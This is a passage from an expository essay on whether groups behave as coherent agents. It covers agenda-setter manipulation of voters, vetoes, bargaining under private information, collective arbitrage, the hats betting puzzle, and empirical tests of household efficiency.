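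### How a setter defeats far-sighted voters

The limit also disappears if the setter can wait for the result of each vote before choosing her next proposal. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four options, three voters, and a setter who has no vote.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
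| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The group starts with z, which the setter likes least. A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x, but all three voters prefer z to w. So z covers w, and if the list were fixed in advance, the setter could get x at best.

Now suppose there are three rounds of voting, and she can choose each proposal as she goes. We work backwards from the last round, when she proposes her favorite of the options that will pass. If the group still has z, only y can beat it, so the group ends up with y. If it has y, she proposes x, and if it has x, she proposes w.

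With two rounds left and z in place, she proposes y. The voters know that keeping z would lead to y in the last round, while accepting y would lead to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so the proposal passes. If the group already has y at this stage, she proposes x. Rejecting x would still lead to x in the last round, while accepting it would lead to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so this proposal also passes.

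| What the group has | Result with one round left | With two rounds left | With three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

So in the first round, rejecting y would eventually lead to x, and accepting it would lead to w. Voters 1 and 3 accept y. They then vote for x in the second round and w in the third, each time because they would otherwise end up with x.

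The group has gone from z to w, although voters 1, 2 and 3 all prefer z. Each of them is coherent, looks ahead correctly and votes for the better of the two outcomes on offer. They can't keep z, because voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y in the last round, and everyone knows this from the start. Short-sighted voters would have accepted the same three proposals, so foresight doesn't help them here.

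### When the setter can do this

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the setter always gets her favorite outcome if and only if the situation is manipulable, meaning that for every option except her favorite, there is another that both she and a majority of the voters prefer. With four options, three rounds are enough. If a majority had preferred x to w in the example, she would have been stuck at x.

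If each voter judges policies by how far they are from the voter's own ideal point, manipulability almost always holds when there are three or more issues, even if the voters nearly agree and the setter wants something far from what any of them wants. A setter who faces a decision on only one or two issues may therefore gain by bundling in another, even one already settled the way she likes.

Money makes her task easier still. When a policy can include payments between people, she can take something from one voter and use it to make everyone else better off, including herself. If a proposal needs q votes out of n, she can do without the support of n − q voters in any one round, and she needs at most

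n / (n − q)

rounds, rounded up, to get everything. With nine voters and a simple majority of five, that is three rounds. If eight votes are needed, it is nine. Under a unanimity rule the denominator is zero, and the method fails. She doesn't actually have to pay anyone, because voters accept each proposal to avoid the worse outcome that would follow if they refused.

The setter also benefits from a deadline. Suppose instead that voting in the four-option example can continue indefinitely, and stops only when she proposes what the group already has or the voters reject a proposal. From x, the group would move to w and stay there. If the group has y, voters 2 and 3 will refuse x because they know it would lead to w, and they prefer y to w. The group therefore moves from z to y and stops. With a deadline, she could offer x in the last round, when nobody had to worry about what she would propose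 next. This is why two-round voting from z ended in x and three-round voting ended in w.

Diermeier and Fong, and later Anesi and Seidmann, did the first analyses of such open-ended voting and found that it weakens the setter in general. Ali and colleagues add that several rounds would be better for her than one, but unlimited rounds never would be. She may therefore want to invent a crisis that forces a decision by a certain date.

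These results come from a model in which one person makes all the proposals and knows what every voter wants. Evidence from real legislatures at least points the same way. Ali and colleagues cite Berry and Fowler, who found that committee chairs in the US Congress have disproportionate influence on policy, and Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with power over procedure. Neither finding shows that chairs lead their colleagues to outcomes that everyone dislikes.

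### Protection without a veto

A group whose members differ on only one issue is safer. Suppose three committee members would ideally spend $2 million, $5 million and $9 million, and each prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. The middle member's $5 million beats every other budget in a majority vote, so there is no cycle. A setter who wants $9 million can still exploit a bad starting point. If the current budget is $4 million, she can get just under $6 million, which the middle member likes slightly better, but more rounds of voting won't get her any further.

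The group could vote on each issue separately to keep her from bundling them, but this can be expensive. For example, three projects might each be worth $5 to a different member and cost the other two members $1 each. If the group votes on them separately, each project fails by two votes to one, even though passing all three as a package would give every member a net gain of $3.

Open-ended voting has a different drawback: the group can't guarantee that it will finish, so the method doesn't work for a decision with a fixed date, such as next year's budget. Even an uncertain deadline protects the group only temporarily. If payments are possible and the deadline becomes known three rounds ahead, a setter who needs only a simple majority can still take everything.

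The voters could also make a pact. In the four-option example, voters 1 and 3 could agree to reject every proposal and keep z, which both prefer to w. They are a majority, so the setter could not stop them. But voter 2 could then offer voter 3 a pact to adopt y, which they both prefer to z. That would give voter 1 her worst outcome, so she would offer voter 2 a pact for x, which they both prefer to y. That would give voter 3 his worst outcome, and he could win voter 1 back by proposing the original pact for z.

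The pacts now cycle as the votes did. Schwartz's *Cycles and Social Choice* treats this as the basic instability of majority rule: whatever a group with cyclic preferences chooses, some of its members have both the power and a reason to replace it. If the first pact is binding, it stops the setter, but the excluded member must accept what the other two chose. A pact among all three can't be outbid in this way. They all prefer keeping z to ending up with w, though voters 2 and 3 might hold out for y. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voting blocs would weaken a setter.

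Requiring more votes makes cycles harder to construct but doesn't rule them out. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider someone who chooses one option over another if it is better on at least eleven of twelve qualities. With twelve options, this rule can still produce a cycle, and so can a vote among twelve people that needs eleven votes to make a change. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, found that raising the number of votes required can even let the setter extract more from the voters. In his model, the setter keeps making proposals until one passes, and each voter has some private information about the situation they all face.

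### What a veto costs

*Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* notes that the instability found under majority rule extends to every voting rule that gives no member a veto. If any member has a veto, nobody can charge the group for a series of changes that returns it to where it started, because every change must leave that member better off.

This protection reduces the other members' influence. In the four-option example, the group keeps z if only voter 1 has a veto, ends up with x if only voter 2 has one, and ends up with y if only voter 3 has one. In each case, the veto holder gets their favorite. When payments are possible, a setter can still take everything from the members without a veto, as long as she leaves the veto holder no worse off.

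Giving everyone a veto protects every member but blocks many worthwhile changes. Suppose a group of five votes each month on a proposal that would give four members $3 each and cost the fifth $1, with each member taking one turn as the loser. Under majority rule all the proposals pass, and over five months each member gains $12 and loses $1. Under a unanimity rule the month's loser vetoes every proposal, so each member misses out on a net gain of $11.

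If a hostile setter writes the proposals, majority rule does worse than unanimity. She might offer three members $1 each and take $4 from each of the other two, rotating the victims so that everyone is in the majority three months out of five. Majority rule then costs each member $5 over the five months, while a unanimity rule costs them nothing. With these figures, majority rule is better for everyone unless more than about two thirds of the proposals are hostile.

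Vetoes also block more good proposals as the group grows. If each member independently objects to 5 percent of otherwise good proposals, a group of three will pass 86 percent of them under a unanimity rule. A group of twenty will pass 36 percent, and a group of a hundred will pass fewer than 1 percent.

A veto also doesn't help with proposals that never come to a vote. If the four-option group starts with w instead of z, all three voters would switch to z, but w is the setter's favorite, so she has no reason to propose anything else. To get from w to z, the voters need the right to make their own proposals.

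With that right and the power to make binding agreements, the group of five could keep its vetoes and still collect most or all of the $11 each. Its members could agree in advance to let all the proposals of the first kind through, since each expects to gain four times for every loss. Alternatively, the four winners could pay the month's loser a little over $1 to withdraw the veto. Under majority rule, the group collects the same gains without any such agreement, but the hostile setter can then exploit it.

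## When members decide separately or cannot make binding deals

Four members who want to buy off a fifth member's veto need to know what the proposal costs her. If it costs her $1 but only she knows that, she can say it costs her $5, and they must either pay that much or risk losing the proposal. The contract between the two diners also relied on each knowing what the other wanted and keeping his word. Whether exploitation makes the whole coherent, or only its members, depends largely on how often members can count on knowing what the others want and on deals being kept.

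### A sale that should have happened

A seller values his bicycle at $50, and a buyer values it at $70. Any price in between would leave both better off. But each knows only their own value and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100.

Suppose both write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the bicycle sells for the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium of this game, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. A seller with value s asks for ⅔s + $25, and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + $8.33. Our seller therefore asks for $58.33 and our buyer offers $55, so there is no sale, though neither has acted foolishly. Asking for more than the bicycle is worth to him sometimes loses the seller a sale, but it raises the price in the sales that go through. With these strategies, a sale happens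 only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's.

Changing the rules would not help. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other bargaining procedure gives this pair a larger expected gain. Their general theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible object, and has these premises:

- Each party knows their own value for the object but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
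- Each value could lie anywhere in some interval, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both parties care only about expected gains in money and the object, so neither minds risk.
- Either can refuse to take part after learning their own value, and no outsider puts in money.

No bargaining procedure can then guarantee that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

A mediator could get honest answers by giving each party the whole gain. She would charge the buyer the seller's value, $50, and pay the seller the buyer's value, $70. Neither could profit by lying, because what each says affects whether the sale happens but not the price they face. But the mediator would have to add $20 of her own. Her average payout over all the pairs who might come to her would be $16.67, which equals the average gain from trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy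 is enough.

This counts against Wentworth and Lorell's suggestion that someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts a market lacks, because a broker who tried to make every worthwhile bicycle sale happen would lose money.

The theorem shows that some gains go unclaimed, but not that most do. In the bicycle case, 44 percent of the worthwhile sales fail, but the pair lose only 16 percent of the possible gain because the failed sales are those in which the two values are close. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, found that private information eliminates at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's. The problem also shrinks in larger markets. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), auctions in which both buyers and sellers submit prices use private information increasingly well as the number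 of traders grows. Private information should therefore hamper two business partners more than a stock exchange.

The theorem does not cover some pairs because they don't fit its premises. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two parties can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who bargain over two assets. If the assets are worth more together than apart, like two halves of a building plot, full efficiency is possible when each party owns one but impossible when one party owns both. If the assets are substitutes, the reverse is true. Who owns what, which is the hidden state in Wentworth's market, can therefore determine whether a group can claim all its gains.

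Timing matters too. Before learning their own values, the buyer and seller could each pay the mediator $8.33 to run her scheme, and each would expect to gain $16.67 from it. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found efficient procedures of this kind that need no subsidy. But a seller who then learns that the bicycle is worth $90 to him expects to gain only 50 cents, and will want his $8.33 back. David and John's contract also had to be made early and be binding.

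If the parties can't sign a deal early, they miss gains that a single owner of both the money and the bicycle would take. Wentworth described this pattern, in which the whole is weakly efficient but only its members are coherent, and it holds however clever the members are.

### A profit that neither member can make alone

Members may also miss gains because they can't trade in the same markets. *Collective Arbitrage and the Value of Cooperation* (Biagini, Doldi and colleagues, 2023) studies groups in which each member can trade in only some markets. An arbitrage is a trade that costs nothing to enter, cannot lose money and might make some. A group has a collective arbitrage if its members can trade in their own markets at no initial cost and make payments to one another that add up to zero, so that nobody loses money and at least one member might gain.

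Their numerical example fits two trading desks at a bank. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 50 cents in desk 1's market and a sixth of a dollar in desk 2's. Desk 1 sells ten tickets for $5, and desk 2 buys twelve for $2. The desks agree that desk 2 will pay desk 1 $5 if it rains and desk 1 will pay desk 2 $2 if it stays dry.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Desk 1's trade | −$5 | +$5 |
| Desk 2's trade | +$10 | −$2 |
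| Desk 1 after the payment | $0 | $3 |
| Desk 2 after the payment | $5 | $0 |

Neither desk could make a riskless profit alone, because each can trade tickets at only one price. The bank could just as easily have lost money. If desk 1 had bought ten tickets and desk 2 had sold twelve, each at its market's going price, the bank would have lost $5 in rain and $3 in dry weather. Christensen's couple lost their dollar in the same way.

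How consistent the group must be depends on which payments its members can make to one another. Biagini and colleagues show that if members can exchange only fixed sums, there is no collective arbitrage as long as no member has an arbitrage alone. If payments can depend on any event, avoiding collective arbitrage requires that a single trader with access to all the markets would have no arbitrage either. Rain tickets would then have to cost the same in both markets. Groups that can make only some of these payments face a requirement between these two. The group as a whole therefore has to be consistent only to the extent that its members can exchange with one another, and even when they can make any payment, this makes prices agree but does not give the bank a utility function.

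The payments also require a binding agreement. If it rains, desk 2 has $10 and owes $5. It would do better to keep all $10, but desk 1 would then lose $5. In dry weather, desk 1 has the same reason to keep the $2 it owes. Both can afford to pay, since the money comes out of their winnings. But if each expects the other to default and neither can risk a loss, they won't trade, and the bank forgoes a profit that both desks know about.

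A bank can order its desks to pay, while independent traders might rely on the prospect of future business. Suppose that rain and dry weather are equally likely, and that neither trader would risk trading without the agreement. The agreement is worth $2.50 a round on average to the trader in desk 2's position, who can gain $5 once by breaking it. She has reason to keep her word if she expects at least two more rounds. But if both traders know which round is the last, neither has a reason to pay in that round, and the same reasoning can then undo the agreement in each earlier round. Economists have tested how well married couples keep such promises.

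### When cooperation would benefit everyone

Riskless profits are an extreme case. In *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents*, Doldi, Frittelli and Maggis (2026) ask when some exchange among members would raise every member's expected utility. They assume that each member has already traded optimally in their own market. Each member then has a private price for any further payment, at which they would be indifferent to buying a small amount of it.

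The theorem gives an exact condition. If members can make fixed side payments, an exchange that benefits everyone exists if and only if there is some permitted exchange for which

E₁[Y₁] + … + Eₙ[Yₙ] > 0

Yᵢ is the amount member i receives (negative when i pays), and Eᵢ[Yᵢ] is its value at i's private prices. In the paper's example, the right to $1 if a particular event occurs is worth 50 cents to one member and 35.2 cents to the other. Both gain if the second sells the first a small amount of this right at 42.6 cents per dollar of payout. The members have no arbitrage, either alone or together.

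Given some technical conditions, a collective arbitrage always makes such an exchange possible, but the exchange can also be possible without one. If no collective arbitrage exists and each member can already buy any pattern of payoffs in their own market, the members have nothing left to gain, because their private prices match market prices that already agree. Otherwise, Doldi and colleagues conclude, some exchange will benefit everyone unless the members' preferences line up in a special way.

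If there are no markets and everyone's wealth is certain, whether two people can both gain from a bet depends only on whether their beliefs differ. Suppose Christensen's couple kept separate accounts. The wife, who thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain, could pay her husband 37.5 cents for a promise of $1 if it rains. He puts the chance at 25 percent, so each expects to gain 12.5 cents. If the stakes are small enough, both will want a bet like this however much they dislike risk.

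These results favor Soares insofar as they show that groups usually have something to gain from dealing with one another. But the theorem establishes only that a good exchange exists. The members still have to find it, when each knows only their private prices, and then honor it. Doldi and colleagues also leave open whether there is always an exchange that both benefits everyone and is Pareto efficient, meaning that no one could gain further without someone else losing.

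### Three hats and a common purse

Most of these failures come from conflicting interests, but a story in *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) seems to show that a group with a single shared goal can fail too.

Three players share a purse and want only to maximize the money in it. In the dark, each puts on a hat whose color, black or white, depends on the toss of a fair coin. Six of the eight equally likely combinations include both colors, so the probability of mixed colors is 3/4. A bookie offers to sell the group one bet that pays $4 if the colors are mixed. He charges $3, which is the fair price, so any of the players should be willing to buy it.

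Then the lights go on, and each player sees the other two hats but not her own. At least one player always sees two hats of the same color. The colors are mixed only if her own hat is different, so she now thinks the chance of mixed colors is 1/2. The bookie offers to buy back one bet of the same kind for $2, which is fair by her estimate. If she sells it, the two $4 payments cancel and the group loses $1 whatever the colors are.

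All three players started with the same beliefs, updated them correctly and had the same aim. They also knew from the start that someone would come to think the chance was 1/2. A single person who knows she will later think the chance is 1/2 should think so already, and Bas van Fraassen showed that a bookie can exploit her if she doesn't. In the group, however, the hats determine which player comes to hold that opinion.

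In *The Puzzle of the Hats* (2010), Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the trick fails because a rational player will refuse to sell the second bet. Suppose all three players plan to volunteer to sell it whenever they see two matching hats, and Carol sees two black ones. If her own hat is also black, the others will volunteer too, so the group will win $2 without her. If her hat is white, she is the only volunteer, and her offer costs the group $2. By staying silent, she avoids the loss without giving up the win, which raises the group's expected gain from $0 to $1.

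The bookie's acceptance would also tell her something. If the colors are mixed, he is certain to take her offer, because there is no other. If all the hats match, he picks her from three volunteers one time in three. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the colors are mixed, given that he takes her offer, is

(1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4

At that probability, Carol would lose $1 on average by selling a $4 bet for $2. So she can believe that the chance is 1/2 and still be right not to offer a bet at those odds. Her credence, or degree of belief, differs from her betting rate, the odds at which she should offer to bet.

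The same reasoning applies if each player volunteers only some of the time. In the only equilibrium where all three follow the same strategy, nobody sells, and the bookie is left with one fair bet.

The shared goal matters once the bookie improves his terms, for example by accepting $3.80 instead of $4 when he wins the second bet. It then pays for players to volunteer occasionally. Players who care about the group's total money will volunteer about 5 percent of the time when they see matching hats. Players who care only about their own money will volunteer about 10 percent of the time, which eliminates the entire expected gain. In *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), Bovens and Rabinowicz compare these self-interested players to fishermen who put too many boats on the sea.

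They find a similar problem in juries that can convict only unanimously. A juror's vote to acquit changes the result only if everyone else has voted to convict. If the others voted on their own impressions of the evidence, their agreement is a strong sign of guilt, so a juror who leans towards innocence may have reason to vote guilty. But if everyone reasons this way, the jury may convict someone whom every juror privately thought innocent.

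In the hats case, the players can't talk and never agree on the probability, but the group avoids the sure loss because each player treats her choice as one part of a plan for all three. If the players instead bet on their beliefs, they lose the dollar, although nothing is wrong with those beliefs. Exploitation is therefore a reason to change the rule that turns beliefs into offers.

This protection depends on the players starting from the same beliefs and trusting one another to reason well. It doesn't help Christensen's couple. Each spouse considers their own bet fair whatever the other does, so thinking about the other's choice gives neither a reason to refuse.

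### A coherent pool with incoherent members

A group can also maximize expected utility as a whole if its members follow a rule that none of them would follow alone. Suppose two traders pool their money and split it equally before each round. They want the pool to grow as fast as possible in the long run, so they maximize the expected logarithm of the pool's total. They can't coordinate during a round, so both follow the same rule.

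In each round, each trader can bet a fraction f of her money on her own fair coin. She gets back 3f if she wins and nothing if she loses, so her money is multiplied by 1 + 2f or by 1 − f. A trader on her own would choose f to maximize

½ log(1 + 2f) + ½ log(1 − f)

which gives f = 1/4. With two traders, there is a one in four chance that both win, a one in four chance that both lose, and an even chance that one wins and the other loses. In that last case the pool is multiplied by 1 + f/2. They should maximize

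¼ log(1 + 2f) + ½ log(1 + f/2) + ¼ log(1 − f)

The best f solves 8f² + 5f − 4 = 0, so each trader should bet about 46 percent of her money instead of 25 percent, because a win on the other's coin would partly cover her loss. With more traders, each can bet closer to everything, but none should bet it all, since they might all lose at once.

Betting 46 percent doesn't make a trader incoherent, because someone less averse to risk would bet the same share if only her own money were involved. But other gambles produce incoherent choices. Suppose each trader can keep her money or take a gamble that is equally likely to multiply it by ten or divide it by a thousand.

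| Rule that both traders follow | Equally good sure change in the pool |
|---|---|
| Keep the money | None |
| Gamble | Loss of 29% |
| Flip a coin to decide whether to gamble | Gain of 18% |

The traders should rank the coin flip above both options it chooses between. As with Diamond's indivisible prize, no expected-utility maximizer would rank them that way. The flip helps because it makes the traders less likely to do the same thing. If both always gamble, they are both ruined one time in four. If each flips a coin first, they are both ruined one time in sixteen.

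If the members could agree that one would gamble and the other wouldn't, neither would need a coin, and the pool would do even better, gaining the equivalent of a sure 66 percent. Their strange preference therefore substitutes for coordination.

It also depends on treating each trader as choosing gambles for her own money. The best rule of this kind has each trader gamble about 37 percent of the time. If one trader follows it, the expected logarithm of the pool is the same whatever the other trader does, so the other trader loses nothing by following it too. She is coherent again if we describe her as caring about the pool and knowing the first trader's rule.

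Selection could favor either kind of behavior, depending on whose results it acts on. In the first example, a separate account of each trader's bets would typically grow by 6.1 percent a round if the trader bet 25 percent, but by only 1.8 percent if the trader bet 46 percent. The pool, in contrast, grows by 9.2 percent if both bet 25 percent and by 11.9 percent if both bet 46 percent. Replacing the traders whose accounts grow slowest will therefore push bets down towards 25 percent, while replacing the pools that grow slowest will push them up towards 46 percent.

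## Evidence from households

Married couples are well placed to strike good bargains because they usually know each other's wants and deal with each other every day. Economists have spent decades testing how well couples bargain, mostly by studying what they buy.

Economists compare two models of the family. The unitary model treats a family as one person with one utility function. The collective model gives each member their own utility function and assumes nothing about how they decide except that the outcome is Pareto efficient. Chiappori and Meghir (2014), in *Intrahousehold Inequality*, defend this assumption by arguing that affection, social norms, legal contracts and the prospect of future dealings help spouses keep their agreements.

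An efficient couple, A and B, acts as if it were maximizing

μ · u_A + u_B

within its budget. Here μ is A's bargaining weight relative to B's. The formula looks like Harsanyi's weighted sum, but the weight can change with prices, incomes and anything else that affects the spouses' bargaining positions. If it never changes, the couple behaves like a single maximizer and the collective model reduces to the unitary one.

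When spouses care only about their own purchases and share no goods, an efficient couple in effect divides its budget and lets each spouse spend their part as they like. Economists call this division the sharing rule. A spouse with more bargaining weight gets a larger share.

### What a price change reveals

Suppose a couple spends $100 a week on tea, coffee and bread, which each cost $1 a pound. Each spouse controls half the budget. The wife always spends half of her money on tea, a tenth on coffee and the rest on bread. The husband spends a tenth on tea, half on coffee and the rest on bread. Together they buy 30 pounds of tea, 30 of coffee and 40 of bread.

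The price of coffee now rises by 1 cent, and the couple gets an extra 30 cents, just enough to keep buying what it bought before. The resulting change in its purchases is a compensated price response. If the budget is still split equally, the couple buys 0.09 pounds more tea. If the price of tea had risen by 1 cent instead, with the same compensation, the couple would have bought 0.09 pounds more coffee.

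For any single utility maximizer, with utility held fixed, the response of coffee purchases to the price of tea equals the response of tea purchases to the price of coffee. Let E be the least money the chooser needs to reach a given level of utility. If the price of coffee rises by a cent a pound, E rises by a cent for each pound bought, so the derivative of E with respect to the price of coffee is the amount of coffee bought. The response of coffee to the price of tea is therefore a second derivative of E, taken once with respect to each price. The response of tea to the price of coffee is the same derivative taken in the other order, and the order doesn't change the result. The Slutsky matrix, a table of every good's response to every price, is therefore symmetric.

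Now suppose the wife's parents grow coffee and buy bread. When coffee becomes more expensive relative to bread, her bargaining position improves because she could return to a richer home if the marriage failed. Suppose each one-cent rise in the price of coffee moves 10 cents of the budget from her husband to her, and each one-cent rise in the price of bread moves 10 cents from her to him. When she gains 10 cents, she spends 5 cents more on tea and he spends 1 cent less, so the couple buys 0.04 pounds more tea. They also buy 0.04 pounds less coffee and the same amount of bread.

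| Change in purchases, in hundredths of a pound | Tea up 1 cent | Coffee up 1 cent | Bread up 1 cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | −21 | 9 + 4 = 13 | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| Coffee | 9 | −21 − 4 = −25 | 12 + 4 = 16 |
| Bread | 12 | 12 | −24 |

The table is no longer symmetric, since tea responds to the price of coffee by 13 and coffee to the price of tea by 9. The changes that break the symmetry are (0, 4, −4) for tea, (0, −4, 4) for coffee and (0, 0, 0) for bread. Each of these rows is a multiple of the first, so the table of changes has rank one. With any number of goods, the rank would still be one, or zero if every entry were zero, because prices break the symmetry only by moving the bargaining weight, which is a single number.

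Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010) give the general result in *The Economics of the Family*. For an efficient household with k members, the observed matrix is a symmetric matrix plus a second matrix of rank at most k − 1, because the household has k − 1 relative weights. For a couple, that rank is at most one. If the household is efficient and the rank is two, at least three people must have a say. In principle, economists could use this to tell from a family's purchases whether a teenage child is one of its decision makers.

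The test needs data on many more goods than the household has members. With only three goods, some rank-one correction can always restore symmetry, so the couple above could not have failed the test. Passing proves only that an efficient household could have made these choices. Similarly, Wentworth's result about committees did not show that the committee was real.

### Whose money it is

A unitary family chooses as a single agent, so its purchases depend on its total income and not on who earns it. If the wife's pay rises by $100 and the husband's falls by $100, the family should buy exactly what it bought before. This prediction is called income pooling. In a collective family, the same change may give the wife's preferences more weight and so alter what the couple buys.

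Economists use the term distribution factors for things that can affect the bargaining weight without changing anyone's tastes or the total budget. Examples include each spouse's share of income, divorce laws and the local ratio of men to women. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) lists many studies that reject income pooling. It also describes Duflo's work on South Africa, where the government extended the state pension to a large black population it had previously left out. The effect on children's health depended heavily on whether a man or a woman received the money.

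An efficient couple should pass a different test. All distribution factors work through the same weight, so their effects must be proportional. If a rise in the wife's pay changes spending on tea twice as much as a new divorce law does, it must also change spending on coffee twice as much as the law does.

Income pooling can hold even when no single person makes the household's choices. *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models* (Lechene and Preston, 2000) studies couples in which each spouse spends their own income and takes the other's spending as given. If both pay towards all the goods they share, moving $10 from the husband to the wife doesn't change what the couple buys, because she pays $10 more towards the shared goods and he pays $10 less.

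A failure of income pooling also doesn't always rule out a single chooser. Many studies compare different couples, and each couple might have decided at marriage how much weight to give each spouse's preferences and kept to it. Wives with higher incomes might then have more say even though every couple was maximizing a fixed utility function. To rule this out, researchers have to follow the same couples over time.

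### Canadian and Russian couples

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, applied these tests to Canadian surveys of household spending. People living alone passed the symmetry test, but couples failed both that test and the test of income pooling. The couples' purchases were still consistent with every restriction of the collective model. The singles' results make it less likely that the couples failed because of bad price data or a poor statistical model.

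Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, did not assume a particular formula for demand. They tracked purchases of 21 kinds of goods by 108 single people and 148 childless couples in Russia over eight survey rounds between 1994 and 2003. Everyone in the sample had a job. A household fails their single-chooser test if, for example, it buys one basket when it could have afforded another, then later buys the second when the first would have cost less.

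None of the single people failed, but 31 of the 148 couples (21 percent) did. All the couples passed the collective test, even a stricter version in which each spouse had to receive at least 40 percent of the budget. A weight fixed at marriage can't explain the 31 failures, because the test compares each couple only with itself. Changing tastes could explain them, but the single people showed no sign of changing tastes over the same years.

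The couples' perfect score on the collective test is only weak evidence that they cooperate. In simulations, households that spent at random failed the single-chooser test about 13 percent of the time and the stricter collective test only about 2 percent. A sample of 148 random spenders would therefore produce about three failures of the collective test, compared with none among the real couples. This is reasonable evidence that the couples weren't all spending at random, but it does little to rule out the more plausible alternative that spouses choose sensibly for themselves without cooperating.

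### Whether the tests would notice inefficiency

When spouses don't cooperate, they tend to spend too little on the things they share, because each counts only their own benefit. *The Power of Tests for Pareto Efficiency Within the Family* (Naidoo, 2014) shows that many popular tests can't detect this. If all the households in a survey face the same prices, distribution factors can affect an uncooperative couple by changing the wife's share of its wealth. That share is a single number, like a bargaining weight, so the effects are again proportional and the couple passes the tests.

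Tests that use price changes can better distinguish efficient couples from uncooperative ones. Lechene and Preston found that when uncooperative spouses both contribute to every shared good, the departure from symmetry can have rank two, and the rank is generally higher if one of them contributes to only some of the goods. The Canadian couples' results are therefore evidence of efficiency, but they don't prove it, because noisy data may hide a higher rank and two uncooperative spouses with identical tastes can also produce a rank of one.

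Some methods of working out who gets what in a household also assume that people keep the same tastes when they marry. *It's complicated* (2026) derives a test of this assumption that uses only household totals, without following anyone through a marriage or divorce.

Naidoo lists twenty studies of how families allocate resources. Thirteen support the hypothesis that families do so efficiently, and only two reject it outright. Both of those are about farmland, where a researcher can see waste directly instead of inferring it from what families buy.

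### Two plots in the same family

*Gender, Agricultural Production and the Theory of the Household* (Udry 1995) uses a survey of 150 farming households in six villages in Burkina Faso. Husbands, wives and other adults each ran their own plots, and survey workers visited about every ten days to record the work and the harvests. Extra labor and manure do less good on a plot that already has plenty, so an efficient household would give the same amount of each to two similar plots with the same crop, whoever ran them.

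In these households, women's plots yielded about 30 percent less than similar plots on which men in the same household grew the same crop in the same year. The men's plots received more work from men and children, and nearly all the manure. Udry also found that household heads got higher yields than their sons and other men in the family, so the differences were not only between husbands and wives.

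Udry estimated that moving labor and manure between plots within a household would have raised output of the crops concerned by about 6 percent, and that moving them across all the households in a village would have raised it by 13 percent. The loss within households was smaller, but still substantial for people with an average income below $100 a year.

Udry tested several explanations for the gap, including worse land, longer walks to the plots and different farming methods, and none accounted for it. Differences in soil that the survey missed remain possible. The obvious deal, in which the husband farms some of his wife's land and pays her for it, was hard to make because these villages had almost no market for renting land and he had no financial asset that would give her the same income year after year. The plot she received at marriage was a way to guarantee her a share of what the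 couple produced.

*The Profits of Power* (Goldstein and Udry, 2008) reports an even larger gap in southern Ghana. On similar plots of maize and cassava, wives earned about 900,000 cedis less per hectare than their husbands, in an area where the average profit was about 600,000. The whole difference arose because wives left their land fallow for shorter periods. Farmers could lose a plot while it lay fallow. The annual risk ranged from about 20 percent for men with local political office, on their own lineage's land, to over 40 percent for women without office, on other land.

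By a rough estimate, giving all of a household's plots the same fallow period would raise average farm profits by 60,000 cedis, or a quarter, but the median household would gain nothing.

The Ghanaian losses are weak evidence that couples bargain badly. Goldstein and Udry reject that explanation because individual farmers also left their more secure plots fallow for longer than their less secure ones. Even an efficient couple would shorten the fallow period on land it might lose. Insecure land rights are a less convincing explanation for Burkina Faso, where plots also differed in how much labor they received, because the benefits of labor come at the next harvest.

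The Ghanaian system also shows that waste doesn't always disappear quickly. Goldstein and Udry estimate that it costs the country just under 1 percent of GDP, yet it has lasted. They think it survives because it lets lineages give land to members who need it.

### Whether spouses can commit to a plan

A couple can make efficient decisions every week and still miss gains over a lifetime. Suppose two spouses agree at marriage to support each other through bad luck. If the husband later loses his job, the agreement protects his share of their spending, even though his bargaining position is worse. Under full commitment, the weights on each spouse's preferences stay constant. *Commitment and the dynamics of household labor supply* (2026) describes how economists test for full commitment by checking whether new shocks change these weights.

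Mazzocco's *Household Intertemporal Behaviour* (2007) developed such a test, and Naidoo lists the result as a rejection of full commitment among American households. A test published in 2025, also on American data, strongly rejected both full commitment and no commitment at all. Most likely, spouses keep their promises up to a point. But constant weights are efficient only if the spouses share beliefs. In Critch's formula, weights should shift when one member's predictions prove correct, so some shifts may result from a good contract.

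A couple who can't commit to a plan can look inconsistent over time even though each spouse is consistent. Suppose the wife values a reward 5 percent less for each year of delay, the husband values it 20 percent less, and they give both views equal weight. They can have a treat worth $100 in ten years or one worth $110 in eleven. They choose the later one, because the husband hardly cares about anything so far off and the wife's patience decides. Ten years later, the husband cares a great deal about the treats. With equal weights again, the couple value $110 in a year at only $96.25, so they will pay $3 to have the $100 treat at once, which they could have had for free by choosing it at the start.

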